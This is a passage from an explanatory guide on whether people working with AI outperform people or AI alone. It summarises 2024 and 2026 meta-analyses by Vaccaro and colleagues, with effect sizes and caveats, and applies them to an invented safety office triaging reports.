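The safety office could watch three officers use a prototype for a week, fix what confuses them, and then run the trial with other officers. It would need to run the trial before relying on the system to decide which reports go unread.

### Experiments that compared people, AI and both

Researchers in other fields have run many experiments with three of the four conditions: a person alone, AI alone and the two together. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which produced 370 comparisons. The experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI rather than systems that generate text or images.

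The meta-analysis puts the results of different experiments on one scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. For example, if officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 would be a gain of 5 points.

People working with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with an average *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). In the invented example, the officer working with the classifier would score 6.4 points higher than the officer alone, but 2.3 points lower than the better of the two alone. On these averages, the office would get more accurate results by using only the better of the two.

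The averages hide large differences between experiments.

| Type of experiment | *g* compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, with an open-ended product | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI when each works alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when each works alone | −0.54 |

The gain in creation tasks is uncertain because it comes from only 34 comparisons and its confidence interval, −0.09 to 0.48, includes zero. The evidence for a difference between creation and decision tasks is stronger (*p* = 0.006).

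The last two rows matter more to the safety office. One set of experiments illustrates them, using the same interface and equally accurate AI for two tasks. When people classified photographs of birds, they got 81% right alone, the AI got 73%, and together they got 90%. When they tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and together they got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. This explanation fits the results, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

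Choosing the better partner after seeing the results slightly biases this comparison against the combination. Suppose a person and an AI system both have a true accuracy of 80%, and researchers test each on 200 separate reports. One will usually score higher by chance, and the higher score will average about 81.6%. A combination that is also right 80% of the time will then appear about 1.6 points worse. This effect is small when one partner is clearly better, so it cannot explain the whole loss. The office can avoid it by using a pilot study to decide which partner to compare with the full system.

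The 2024 results have more serious limits for interactive systems. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision. This arrangement is similar to the plain display in the office's trial, but very different from one in which an officer corrects a model, explores data or supervises agents. The meta-analysis also included only experiments that scored the AI alone and the person alone, so it left out work that neither can do without the other. That may include many of the investigations for which people use visual analytics. Most experiments measured a single outcome, such as accuracy. Results varied so much that the average is a poor prediction for any particular office.

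#### The 2026 update

Generative AI has become far more capable since those experiments, but the pattern has persisted. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, very few of which were in the earlier work. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight experiments that had unusual results, this second difference shrank to −0.20.

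Only 54 of the 451 experiments included a test of the AI alone. The other 397 could show that AI helped people, but not whether human involvement improved on the AI's own results. VIS4ML research has the same gap. The 54 experiments may not be typical of the rest. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which may mean that some disappointing results were not published.

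AI agents carried out the new analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, and the analysis updates itself as new papers appear. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI agent from a different developer also checked samples of 30. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full texts, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. However, even if a sample of 30 papers contains no errors, nearly 10% of all the papers could still contain them. Vaccaro and colleagues say larger independent audits are necessary. The new results agree with those from 2024, which people compiled by hand, so it is less likely that extraction errors produced the main findings.

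In the 2024 results, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 results, people with AI had a larger advantage over people alone when the AI explained its output. This is weak evidence for including explanations in a design, because they could have the same effect by persuading people to accept more suggestions from a strong AI, even if they didn't help people notice errors. The researchers also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

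The other result is that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, compared with both people alone and whichever of the two does better alone. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to count as evidence. The newer result is still only a correlation, since tasks that are easy to divide may differ from other tasks in many ways.

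The safety office can test this idea with its own data. Suppose each set of 200 reports in the invented trial contains 140 on the old form and 60 on the new tick-box form.

| | Old form (140) | New form (60) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 108 | 48 | 156 |
| Model alone | 131 | 39 | 170 |
| Model for the old form, person for the new | 131 | 48 | 179 |

Dividing the reports this way would give an accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 86% for the full system. Officers would also read 60 reports instead of 200, which would take three hours instead of ten. However, the office chose this division after seeing the results, so part of the advantage may be luck. It should test the division on a new set of reports and check whether it is more accurate than the model alone.
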